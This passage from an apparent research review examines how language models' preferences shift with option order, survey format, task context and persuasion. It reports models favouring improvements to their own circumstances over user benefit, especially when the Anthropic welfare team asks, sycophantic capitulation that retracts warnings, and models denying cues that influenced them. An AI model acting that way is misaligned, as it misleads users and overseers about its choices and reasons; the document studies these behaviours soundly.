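Indifference does not easily explain the last result. If the model was ignoring the deadline and found $20,000 soon about as good as $100,000 later, then raising the later sum to $500,000 should have made it prefer the later sum. If it was taking the deadline into account, the later sum was worthless and the two options were never close in value. The model also had a representation of time, since its internal activity ordered time horizons from seconds to centuries. When a prompt set no deadline, swapping the options did not change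 its preference. It seems to have had the relevant information but not used it to choose.

Only leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, met the deadline in 95–100% of cases, but the smaller Claude models relied on a simple two-way rule that stopped working at longer horizons.

The researchers also used a standard questionnaire on delayed rewards to estimate how steeply models discount the future. The estimated rates were three to eight times lower than people's. Step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter one more patient, so a discount rate measured without reasoning may not apply to the same model when it reasons.

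### Labels, scales and a neutral answer

Reordering a list of options often changes their labels too, since the option that was "A" becomes "B". In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) varied order and labels separately on questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. One test reversed which label went with which answer, and another replaced the letters with numbers. They also compared three ways of reading a model's answer: the probability of the label, the probability of the whole answer, and the text the model wrote. All three gave unstable results. The measured values also correlated only weakly with the actions the models favoured in everyday scenarios.

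Mazeika and colleagues found much more stability. They repeated their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, in other phrasings, with typing errors, and with labels such as "Red" and "Blue". The fitted utilities remained highly correlated across these changes. But these correlations, like the accuracy of the fits, depend mostly on outcomes that are far apart in value, so many neighbouring outcomes could have swapped ranks without lowering the correlations much.

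Survey formats can change a model's answers by more than typical differences between countries. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 opinion questions to five models. They reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important", and asked for either a number or the full text of an answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between 15 countries. However, neighbouring answers on a four-point scale are 0.33 apart, so an average shift of 0.114 need not take a model from agreement to disagreement.

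In a second experiment, Khan and colleagues had the models judge cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in two contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, while keeping the content and length the same. The models either compared the two versions directly or rated each one separately. Whether they compared or rated the letters made a statistically clear difference on three of the six cultural dimensions tested. The effect was largest for indulgence versus restraint, at 0.168 on a scale from −1 to 1, and almost absent for attitudes to hierarchy, at 0.025. Asking for an explanation before the rating also changed the results on three dimensions. Most of these comparisons were probably close, since both versions made the same case for the same applicant.

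Khan and colleagues also challenged the finding that GPT-4o values lives differently by country. When they had the model compare countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had reported, but it answered "No preference" for every pair once they added a neutral midpoint. They conclude that the forced choice largely produced the apparent ranking.

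That is one possibility, but a model may have a slight, consistent leaning that it reports only when it has to choose. A habit of picking "A" can't explain the ranking, because both groups of researchers presented each pair in both orders. The model could also have learned the neutral answer in training, since developers have obvious reasons to teach it that lives are equal. Varying the number of lives while keeping the neutral answer available would help settle the question. If GPT-4o regards the lives as equal, it should choose two people over one, whichever countries they come from. If it still answers "No preference" when the choice is between ten lives and one, it is probably avoiding the comparison.

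### Short answers and long ones

Most tests of models' values have the model answer with a word or a letter, but people often ask models for several paragraphs. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short and long answers using 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma has to choose between making her health status public, which reflects honesty and courage, and keeping it private, which reflects independence and privacy.

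For short answers, the researchers inferred the importance of each value from the actions a model chose. They used an algorithm designed to rate individual players from the results of team games, treating the values as players and the two actions as teams. For long answers, they told the model to give 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those it favoured most, and measured how early each value appeared.

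The two measures were only weakly correlated in five families of small models. Rankings from answers with five arguments matched poorly with those from longer answers, though rankings from answers with 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other. Training the models to be assistants improved consistency somewhat, and their answers were more consistent on everyday dilemmas than on public issues such as crime and automation.

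Some of the disagreement between formats is probably measurement error. If half the variation in each measure were random, two measures of the same ranking would correlate at only 0.5. One model, OLMo 7B, ranked values inconsistently even when it answered in the same long format several times. The formats also measure slightly different things, because the argument that comes first in an essay may not be the consideration that would decide the case. Nair and Wang tested no model with more than 10 billion parameters, so their results are better evidence of a problem with short questionnaires than of how much the values of leading models vary.

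### Adding an option that should not matter

If an agent has a fixed ranking, adding option C doesn't change whether it prefers A to B. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is stricter, because it also requires the odds of choosing A over B to stay the same. It holds in the simplest random utility models, where each option has a fixed strength and its share of choices is proportional to that strength.

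The condition can be unreasonable even for a consistent chooser. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half, and the bus company then adds a blue bus on the same route. The condition implies that she will use each option a third of the time. More plausibly, she will still drive half the time and divide her other trips between the buses. This is an example of the similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its share from options like it.

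The attraction effect, or decoy effect, works the other way. In the earlier example, lead A had an 80% chance of a $300 job and lead B had a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. A third lead with a 20% chance of a $1,100 job would be clearly worse than B but not clearly worse than A. Nobody should call it first, but experiments on people suggest that adding it would make B more popular.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested whether adding a third portfolio, worse than both of the others, changed a model's odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. A score of 1 means the odds did not change. The 12 models in the full study scored between 0.12 and 0.92, with 0.12 corresponding to a fifteenfold change. But if the odds fall from 1,000 to 1 to about 65 to 1, the model still favors the same portfolio. The score also tends to be lower for more decisive models. When the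 researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but preferences four times as strong, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.50. Low scores are therefore better evidence that adding an option changes the strength of a preference than that it reverses the preference.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) examined how adding an option shifts the odds between the existing ones. In a preregistered experiment in October 2026, the researchers made almost 300,000 calls to jev-1.13.0, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. The model classified customers' requests and news articles by topic. The researchers measured the odds between the right label and its strongest rival, then added a third label and measured those odds again. They used cases in which both original labels had at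 least a 5% chance, and subtracted the variation between identical calls.

Every kind of addition changed the odds, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Even adding a news topic to a list of banking requests changed them, although the topic received at most 0.1% of the probability. A label similar to the wrong answer took probability mainly from that answer and raised the odds of the right one by about 10%, whereas the attraction effect would have lowered them. A label similar to the right answer had no detectable effect in either direction, so similarity explains only part of the pattern.

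Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer had the largest effect. The right answer's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas it would have fallen to about 49% if each option had a fixed strength. The model treated the paraphrase much as the commuter treats the blue bus, except that the paraphrase received about a third, instead of half, of the combined share of the two versions of the wrong answer.

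Longer lists caused larger shifts. With 255 options, most of them unrelated to the request, the odds typically moved by a factor of 2.8. When the researchers asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option, the other options no longer affected the answer, but accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points. An ordinary 4-billion-parameter language model that read all the options in its prompt was more sensitive than jev. Adding a single option typically moved its odds by a factor of two to three.

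These were classification tasks with right answers, and the main results come from one hosted model, so these results are only indirect evidence about preferences. They also don't test the classic decoy effect, because a label that resembles the wrong answer isn't a worse version of it the way the $1,100 job is a worse version of the $1,400 one. A preference experiment with proper decoys could still find an attraction effect.

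### When a strong preference gives way

Changing the order, format or list of options reverses a model's choice when the effect of the change is larger than the model's preference for one option over the other. In Rajput and colleagues' experiment, adding a label that was not a paraphrase changed the model's top choice in 5–6% of all banking requests, but in 14–16% of those where both original labels were plausible.

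Changes of wording follow the same pattern. The portfolio study estimated each model's attitude to risk under three wordings. Its fitted functions predict how each model would choose between a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation and one with a 12% return and a 35% standard deviation. Mistral's Ministral 3 8B would pick the safer portfolio about 67% of the time under the main wording, but the riskier one about 55% of the time under a more compact wording. Gemma 4 31B, which responded much more strongly to differences between portfolios, would pick the riskier one at least three quarters of the time under all three.

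The deadline experiment is the main exception, because position overrode a difference that should have been decisive. It also required more reasoning than the portfolio comparison. When one portfolio has a higher return and less risk, comparing the numbers is enough. With the investments, the model had to combine a deadline with a delay and conclude that one reward would arrive too late. Qwen3-4B didn't act on that conclusion. The leading models' near-perfect scores suggest that greater capability can remove this kind of failure. There is less reason to expect it to remove position effects between nearly equal options, where a model loses little by choosing by position.

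## The same choice inside different tasks

A model usually has to choose between two things as part of another task, such as drafting an article that compares two countries and says which comes out ahead. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) call this larger task the deployment context. They kept the options the same and varied the task. Across more than 1.2 million choices by five models, the answers often changed with the task, although the broad order of each model's preferences stayed the same.

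### Five versions of one question

Each prompt puts the question and its two options between an opening line and a closing line. In the Reddit version, the opening line tells the model that it is writing a Reddit post, and the closing line tells it to make its case in a post and state which option it prefers. Other versions replace the post with a news article, a school essay or a script for a vlog (a video diary). A neutral version only tells the model to compare the options. The model can reason for up to 768 tokens before it answers. It must choose one option and may not refuse or call them equal.

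Trhlik and colleagues changed the task instead of giving the model a character to play, because anyone would expect a model told to play a nationalist to answer like one. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Ranking countries

The first experiment revisits a claim by Francisco Kerche, Matthew Zook and Mark Graham, who asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions about places and concluded that it consistently favours rich, Western ones. Trhlik and colleagues had their models compare 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes" or cooler people. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, were more factual. Each model made 126,000 choices, covering all 105 pairs of countries in both orders, with 20 repeats in every context.

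For each trait, the researchers compared every context with every other. They dropped the choices that changed when the two countries swapped places, about a fifth of the total, and tested whether the rest differed between contexts by more than chance. For Llama 3.3 70B, the choices differed in 22 of 60 tests, or 37%, the same share as across all five models.

Two controls on Llama 3.3 70B suggest that ordinary variability doesn't explain this. When the researchers reworded the extra lines but kept the task, choices shifted in 3 of 30 tests (10%). When they changed the temperature, choices shifted in 8 of 150 (5%), the rate expected by chance at their threshold. Rewording moved a country by an average of 0.36 places out of 15, compared with 1.03 places when the context changed on matters of taste.

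However, the rewording was mild. For example, "You are writing a reddit post" became "You are composing a reddit post". Changing the task evidently matters more than substituting a synonym, but a freer paraphrase might have had a larger effect, as some did in Chandramouli and Gernand's framing experiment.

Compared with their own averages, all five models ranked countries of the Global South higher in vlog scripts and countries of the Global North higher in answer to the bare question. On matters of taste, Llama 3.3 70B ranked Northern countries above Southern ones by an average of 2.7 places in the neutral version but only 0.7 in vlog scripts. An audit that used only bare questions would therefore tend to overstate a model's favouritism towards rich countries. On the two factual traits, the difference was 7.5 places in every context. That is the largest difference possible with seven Northern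 and eight Southern countries, so a stronger preference for the North could not have increased it.

### A stable ranking with unstable neighbours

The second experiment adapts the method of Mazeika and colleagues, who fitted one utility function to thousands of a model's choices. Trhlik and colleagues took 50 outcomes, had each model compare every pair 20 times in each context, and fitted a separate utility function for each context.

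The overall ranking stayed similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between two contexts, where 1 means an identical order. Yet an average of 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts, ranging from 44% for Llama 3.1 8B to 70% for Qwen and Sonnet. Each outcome had ten chances to change, because five contexts form ten pairs. In a single comparison, 21.9% changed rank significantly.

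The correlation can stay this high despite many local reversals, as its formula shows:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of outcomes, d is the change in an outcome's rank, and Σd² adds up the squares of those changes. Fourteen of the 50 outcomes concern human life. Suppose they occupy 14 consecutive places, and a new context exactly reverses their order without moving anything else. Then Σd² is 910, and ρ is 1 − 5,460 ÷ 124,950, or about 0.96. The model would have reversed its ranking of every pair of human-life outcomes, yet the overall correlation would match the average in the experiment.

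The real changes were less extreme, but some were large. For Qwen, the correlation among the human-life outcomes alone fell to 0.42 between the two contexts that differed most. Averaged over the models, the domains moved as follows:

| Domain | Number of outcomes | Average change in rank between two contexts | Share of changes that were significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals saved from death | 9 | 3.1 places | 34% |
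| Human life, by region | 14 | 2.9 places | 24% |
| The model's own preservation | 4 | 2.7 places | 22% |
| AI powers and limits | 6 | 2.7 places | 19% |
| Money gained or owed | 11 | 2.1 places | 20% |
| World events | 6 | 1.4 places | 7% |

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that context matters most where a choice has the least objective basis. But the domains also differ in how far apart their outcomes are in utility. The human-life outcomes are two benefits, a death prevented or a year of healthy life added, repeated for seven regions. A model that values the regions almost equally will give these outcomes similar utilities, so a slight change in utility can move one of them past several others. The world events include a nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, whose order is unlikely to change with ordinary changes of context. Separating the two explanations would require comparing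 subjective and factual choices that are equally close in utility.

Close utilities can't easily explain Sonnet 4.6's choices about money. In Reddit posts it ranked debts much higher than it did elsewhere, and the correlation among its 11 money outcomes fell as low as 0.60. Reversing the order of all five debts alone would lower it only to 0.82. Sonnet also favoured a housing crash more when writing for Reddit. Since it prefers less debt to more everywhere else, either its ranking changed drastically in the Reddit posts or its answers there didn't reflect its own preferences.

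The researchers suggest that sensitivity to context rises with capability, because Sonnet had the highest share of statistically significant changes (33%) and Llama 3.1 8B the lowest (12%). However, outcomes moved about as far on average in Llama (2.7 places) as in Sonnet (2.6). More of Sonnet's changes may have been significant because its answers within each context were steadier, which made shifts easier to detect.

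### Exchange rates that depend on the task

Trhlik and colleagues also measured how much the exchange rates between outcomes varied across the five contexts. They divided one outcome's utility by another's in each context, ignoring signs, and divided the largest of the five ratios by the smallest. The median across pairs of outcomes, averaged over the models, was 2.47. An outcome worth twice as much as another in one context might be worth about five times as much in a different one. Sonnet had the highest median, 3.68, and Llama 3.1 8B the lowest, 1.69.

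These figures are weaker evidence than the changes in rank. Each compares the highest and lowest of five estimates, so random error alone would push it above 1, and the researchers ran the wording and temperature controls only on countries. The average change between two contexts, across all ten pairs, was 1.55-fold.

The ratios also depend on the zero point, which the researchers set at "no change" in every context. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 4 and 2, and a new context makes "no change" one unit worse relative to both. Because "no change" must stay at zero, the two utilities become 5 and 3, and their ratio falls from 2 to 1.67 even though the gap between them is the same. Something similar may have happened with Mistral, whose preference against "no change" was much stronger in Reddit posts.

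The ratio of a life's utility to that of a large sum of money varied 1.89-fold at the median. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a life's monetary equivalent can nearly double, but the ratio compares utilities, not dollars. If each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before, as it does for most people, the monetary equivalent would change by more than the ratio does.

Reasoning seems to widen the spread. When Qwen answered without reasoning, its median spread fell from 2.33 to 1.36, and the share of significant changes in rank fell from 29% to 19%.

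### A limit on AI against a human life

In school essays, Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in vlog scripts and for none in the other three contexts.

One of the 50 outcomes reads "An AI system is prevented from autonomous replication and self-modification", a kind of limit on AI that many safety researchers favour. This wording suggests that the model is not putting its own interests ahead of people's lives, although the finding may sound that way. The finding does not appear to concern a different outcome, in which the model stops an attempt to modify its values. An essay writer could sensibly argue that a limit on self-replicating AI protects many people and so matters more than a single death.

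The reversal may also not reflect a large change in values. Between contexts, AI outcomes moved an average of 1.3 places in Sonnet's ranking and human-life outcomes moved 2.9, which is enough to reorder outcomes that were ranked close together. Still, nobody could have predicted the ranking in school essays from Sonnet's answers to the bare question.

### Guessing what the user wants

A model that is writing a Reddit post may guess what the user wants in the post and choose accordingly, without changing its own ranking. A speechwriter can likewise praise farming to farmers and shipping to dockworkers without changing her mind about either. Trhlik and colleagues leave open this explanation of the models' choices, but point out that the choices depend on context whichever explanation is right.

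If a preference is just a disposition to choose, the models' preferences did change, but why they changed still matters for predicting what a model will do next. A model that has one ranking and tailors its writing to its audience should choose consistently when no audience is involved, while a model whose ranking changes with the task would not. Slovic's view is that people construct preferences while answering. If models do the same, writing an essay might lead a model to weigh different considerations than writing a vlog does, and it would then rank the options differently whatever the user wanted.

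Some of the results fit the idea that the models were guessing. A vlog script is in the first person, so the model is writing lines for the user to speak. A question about which country "you" prefer could therefore refer to the presenter. All five models moved towards the Global South in vlog scripts, as one would expect if they had learned the same conventions from similar training data. Sonnet's preference for debt in Reddit posts makes more sense as an attempt to write an entertaining post than as a view about money.

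Other results are harder to explain this way. Few users would want a model's answer about a country's life expectancy to depend on whether they are writing an essay or a news article, yet choices on the two factual traits shifted between contexts in 31% of tests. The researchers also ran the country experiment on Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning. The opening line still named the type of writing, but the model could output only its choice. Choices shifted in 41 of 60 tests, up from 22. The shifts therefore don't require the model to draft a post and follow its own argument, though it might still guess in a single step what a Reddit user would say.

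### How to tell the two apart

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the user's wishes independently of the task. The simplest version would add the same sentence to every prompt, saying that the user will be equally happy with either answer. Another version would move the choice outside the piece of writing. For example, while drafting a Reddit post about gardening, the model might also decide which of two charities receives $100, after being told that neither the user nor the readers will learn the result. The experimenter could also ask the model, in a separate session, which option it thinks the user would prefer.

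| Change to the experiment | If the model is guessing the user's wishes | If its own ranking changes with the task |
|---|---|---|
| The user welcomes either answer | Differences between contexts shrink or disappear | Differences remain |
| The choice has nothing to do with the piece | Differences shrink or disappear | Differences remain |
| The model predicts the user's wishes separately | Its choices follow its predictions | Its choices shift even where its predictions do not |

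None of these tests would be conclusive by itself, because a model might not believe that the user has no view. Estimating the outcomes' utilities from the model's internal activity, as Mazeika and colleagues did, would also help. If the estimates stayed the same across contexts while the choices changed, that would favour the guessing explanation.

The user's apparent wishes can affect whether a model does a task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, summarises findings on this by an outside group, Eleos AI Research. The model wrote upbeat corporate prose without protest when Eleos instructed it to, but it declined many of these tasks when Eleos said that the user didn't care whether they got done. Its willingness evidently came at least partly from the instruction. The experiment changed only the user's wishes, though, so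 it can't show whether such wishes explain the differences between news articles, essays and vlogs.

### Who is asking, and how

Anthropic tested whether a model's preferences hold when the question is reworded. The company had Mythos Preview choose between pairs drawn from 3,600 tasks, such as interpreting a dog's blood results or designing a language, and complete the one it preferred. From these choices, it calculated an Elo rating for each task, the kind of score used to rank chess players. It then changed the question in four ways. One version was more casual and didn't require the model to do the task, another said that other agents would complete whatever was left over, and two others asked which task seemed most enjoyable or most engaging. The resulting ratings had correlations of 0.73 to 0.89 with one another.

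When the model was asked which task seemed most helpful, the correlation between its answers and its ordinary preferences fell to 0.48. An agent can consider one task more helpful and still prefer another, so this isn't a preference reversal. But it suggests that the model's ordinary choices weren't based only on what it thought would help people most.

The Eleos assessment suggests that these rankings depend on how they are measured. Among harmless tasks, Mythos Preview's stated preferences only weakly predicted which tasks it chose to do. It tended to say it preferred complex and creative tasks, but it did not choose them over simple and concrete ones. But in Anthropic's own test, the model had to complete the task it picked, and it still favoured difficult ones. Eleos tested two earlier versions of the model, which may explain some of the disagreement.

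Changing the person who asks had a larger effect than changing the words. Anthropic offered its models a choice between an improvement in their own circumstances, such as more say over their training, and a small benefit to a user, such as saving several hours of work. The table shows how often they chose the improvement for themselves:

| How the question was put | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
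|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 40% | 47% | 59% |
| By "the Anthropic model welfare team" | 45% | 80% | 83% |
| With a note that training may make models undervalue their own welfare | 57% | 90% | 91% |

One sentence in the document swaps the last two figures for Mythos Preview, but the order here matches the document's main account and the pattern in the other models. Opus 4.6 went from slightly favouring the user to strongly favouring itself. Yet when Anthropic repeated each question 30 times with different wordings and orders, Mythos Preview departed from its majority answer only 8% of the time. As in the country experiment, the answers stayed stable when the wording changed slightly but shifted when the situation changed.

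The obvious explanation is that a model infers from the words "welfare team" what answer the team hopes to hear. In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi argues similarly that an earlier model, Opus 4.7, gave the approved answers for a welfare assessment when it reported its preferences. But a question from people who can improve the model's circumstances also differs in substance from an idle one, so the model might reasonably answer differently, just as an employee might ask for more when someone from human resources is listening.

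Anthropic looked for such inferences in the reasons its models gave. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, Mythos 5 argued that the change would be good for the user in 73% of the responses in which it chose a change to its own circumstances. When Anthropic removed every response containing this argument, the rate at which Mythos 5 chose to have input into its own deployment fell from 74% to 7%, and the rate for knowing basic facts about itself fell from 67% to 0%.

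Removing the responses that mention the user's benefit could produce such a fall even if the stated reasons had no influence on the choices, so the fall does not show that the model chose these things only for the user's sake. Suppose that 74 of 100 responses choose input into deployment and that 72 of those 74 mention the user's benefit, while none of the other 26 do. Removing the 72 leaves 28 responses, of which 2, or 7%, choose input. The same thing would happen if the model chose first and found a reason afterwards, as people did in the choice-blindness experiments. A better test would change the scenario so that the user clearly gains nothing, and check whether the model still chose the intervention.

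The tone of a request also affects which tasks models choose. Anthropic rewrote tasks so that only the warmth of the request varied. Every model was most likely to choose a task when the request was slightly warm, and less likely when it was insulting or heavily flattering. It is again unclear whether tone should count, since the work is the same but the person asking for it is behaving differently.

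### Values in real conversations

These choices all come from tests, whereas Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* covers 309,815 real conversations in which people gave Claude a subjective task. Claude itself labelled which of 339 values, such as warmth or accuracy, each of its responses expressed. The researchers condensed these labels into four scales, including one from warmth to rigour and another from deference to caution. They controlled for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed.

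The models had recognisably different tendencies, but the differences were small compared with the variation between conversations. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference by 0.14 standard deviations and Opus 4.7 towards caution by 0.24. If conversations follow a bell curve along this scale, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one only about 61% of the time. A model can therefore have a stable average tendency that poorly predicts any single response.

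Claude also varied by language, expressing the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality.

The four scales capture only 15% of the variation in expressed values. The other 85% includes labelling mistakes and differences that the scales miss, so not all of it is due to context. Claude could also sound more encouraging in one language while being equally willing to recommend the plan in both, so a difference in tone doesn't establish a difference in preference. Anthropic suggests that Claude may be following the conversational norms of each language. The researchers could control for the values that users expressed, but not for what Claude assumed users wanted to hear.

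## Persuasion, pushback and selling cues

In the experiments on writing tasks, nobody was trying to change the model's answer. Users, sellers and other models often do try, and whether a changed answer is then a preference reversal depends on what they added. Suppose a model has recommended calling lead A before lead B. If the owner replies that A's customer is happy to wait until Friday, the model has a reason to switch to B, and switching for that reason is not a reversal. If the model switches because the description of B comes with a photograph of a sunny beach, it has reversed its preference. Switching because the owner says only "I don't think so" is nearly as clear a reversal, although the owner may know something about the customers, which would make the disagreement weak evidence.

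*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A verdict on a dilemma should stay the same when the wording or narrator changes, but it may reasonably change if the narrator admits to a pattern of bad behaviour. Facts about the person the model is choosing for also count as reasons. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), models picking hotel rooms would in effect pay more for extras if the guest's employer was paying and less if the guest was a student on a tight budget, as a good travel agent would.

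### Arguments from another model

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, gave models 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions, had them talk with a model from another family for ten rounds, and then repeated the questions. GPT-5 changed 55% of its answers after a debate and 73% after the most effective of five styles of one-sided persuasion. Claude 4 Sonnet changed about a quarter of its answers in either case. Some of the questions were requests that one model had accepted and the other had refused, so persuasion may also have changed what a model would agree to do.

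The researchers also had the models choose an action that implied a view, such as booking a vegan restaurant. Claude changed its action in 40% of cases after a debate, more often than it changed its stated answer. Stated answers mostly shifted in the early rounds, while actions kept shifting as the conversation went on.

It is hard to tell how much of this was a response to good arguments. DeepSeek V3.1 changed 38–42% of its answers under each style of persuasion, which suggests that the content of the argument mattered little. Some models also change many answers when asked to reconsider without being given an argument. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), the share of answers changed this way on a test of academic knowledge ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

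*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) had pairs of models assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. The two models gave their verdicts simultaneously, and if they disagreed, each read the other's explanation and answered again. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was paired with GPT-4.1, Claude changed its verdict in 28.2% of the disputes and GPT-4.1 in 3.1%. They agreed in the first round in 66.1% of the disputes, so Claude changed its verdict in about 83% of the disputes where they initially disagreed, and GPT-4.1 in about 9%.

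GPT-4.1's verdict was much easier to sway when the models answered in turn. It tended to adopt the other model's verdict if it read that verdict before giving its own. A judge who weighed an explanation on its merits would reach the same conclusion whether she read it before or after writing her own explanation.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, found a related effect of commitment. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, with answers on a seven-point scale, and then mentioned a position the model had not favoured. When the prompt falsely described this position as the model's own previous answer, GPT-4o preferred it to its original answer 91% of the time. The figure was 44% when the prompt attributed the position to the user and 17% when it attributed it to another AI. People in the choice-blindness experiments similarly defended faces they had rejected. Newer models adopted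 the falsely attributed answer much less often, with GPT-5.4 doing so only 12% of the time. Not all of these changes were reversals, since a move from strongly to mildly preferring the same option also counted.

Wang and Koch also gave the models arguments for positions on the other side of the scale. The models typically moved 30–50% of the way to a position one or two points from their own, but only 7–24% of the way to one at least four points away. People also discount views far from their own. The models' pattern remained when the researchers controlled for how persuasive each argument was, so argument quality did not explain it.

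Willingness to change one's mind is often a virtue, and many people have too little of it on moral questions. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) cites research in which reasoned argument without emotional appeal often failed to change people's moral positions. So being easier to persuade than a person is a flaw in a model only if bad arguments change its answers as readily as good ones. One way to test this would be to have the same persuader argue each side in separate sessions. If the model agreed with the persuader both times, its answers would not depend on the quality of the arguments.

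### Disagreement without a reason

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of models' answers, and asserting something false changed 15–34%. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) found that pushback on trivia questions turned about 42% of right answers into wrong ones but corrected only about 13% of wrong ones. At those rates, pushback lowers accuracy unless the model was initially right less than about 24% of the time (0.13 ÷ 0.55).

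Pressure, like the order of options, matters most when the choice is close. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a mildly worded contrary opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger when the model was nearly undecided than when it was certain. But in the most affected models, about half of the total effect came from questions on which they had been certain. In *Who Flips?* (2026), models were more likely to abandon answers they had hedged.

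*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that between 50% and 99% of the responses first graded as abandoning an answer were actually objections to the challenge itself. For example, when a user said that the model's friends disagreed, the model might reply that it had no friends.

Newer, more capable models give in less often. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) put 60 models through scripted conversations in which a user insisted for four turns on a claim, such as that 5 × 9 is 54. In two sets of conversations, the correlations between a model's capability and how often it gave in were −0.64 and −0.69. Capability and release date are too closely correlated to tell which of them matters.

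Most of the newest models also gave way in one conversation. The user plans to leave nursing school in the last semester to run an Etsy shop, and on the third turn asks, "Can you just be happy for me?" Models gave way in 83% of runs, and all nine OpenAI models released in 2026 gave way every time. A typical model warned the user twice, then congratulated them and apologised for dwelling on the risks. Parikh counts taking back a warning as giving way, and 87% of these responses took back the warning without endorsing the plan. The models stopped recommending the degree, but they may still have ranked it above the shop.

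In a clearer test, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) made five models choose which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. Their paper, *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, reports what happened when they added a short cue, usually a single sentence such as "I personally would prefer to save" followed by one of the groups. On average, a cue moved the models' choices by 15 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points when the researchers only repeated the question.

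Sycophancy can't explain all of these effects, because about 18% of the statistically significant ones went in the opposite direction to the cue. When GPT-5.2 answered without reasoning, most of its significant effects went against the cue. Reasoning weakened the influence of users' preferences and emotional appeals, but strengthened the influence of examples of earlier choices.

The researchers also asked the models whether anything in the prompt had affected them. In 78% of the cases where a cue had backfired, the model identified the cue but denied that it had made a difference. Many of these denials may be true, because if a cue moves the choice rate by 15 points, most individual answers would have been the same without it. But the denials make the models' explanations of little use for detecting a cue's influence.

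Models can also give up a position when other models disagree with them. Wang and Koch had each of seven models argue about a dilemma with three copies of itself. The two least capable models lost confidence with each additional opponent. The other five held their position as long as one copy agreed with them, much as a single ally helps people resist a majority. When all three copies disagreed, these five gave up their position in 41.5% of trials and the two least capable models in 91.5%.

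Models sometimes hold out longer than people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models and people tried to persuade others of assigned claims. Human persuaders conceded in 6.4% of conversations, more often than any model. As one would want, the models conceded more often when defending a falsehood (8% of conversations) than when defending the truth (one of 1,467 conversations).

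### Drift over long conversations

A model's position may also change gradually. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) followed 300 conversations for five turns, and only 31.5% ended with the verdict they had started with. But most changes began from neutrality. The model typically disclaimed personal opinions at first and took the user's side by the end. Such a model has not reversed a ranking, because it gave none at the start. Its preferences look incomplete, and it fills the gap with the user's view.

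In *Model vs. User* (2026), models expressed their values strongly in the first turn and then moved towards the user's values, even when nobody had told them to promote particular values. Models talking to each other also become more agreeable over time, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026).

Other studies found less movement. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), only 1.9–6.4% of the characters that models played changed their values, by the stricter of two measures. That measure understates later changes because it compares a character's first two conversations with its whole history, including those two. *Drift No More?* (2025) tracked how far models strayed from users' instructions and found that the drift levelled off and that reminders reduced it.

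Reading can change a model's answers without any conversation. After Grok 4 read long texts by political authors, it changed 27% of its answers on political issues, compared with 11% when it researched the subject itself. Part of this change may be reasonable, because a one-sided book contains reasons as well as rhetoric.

### What a selling point is worth

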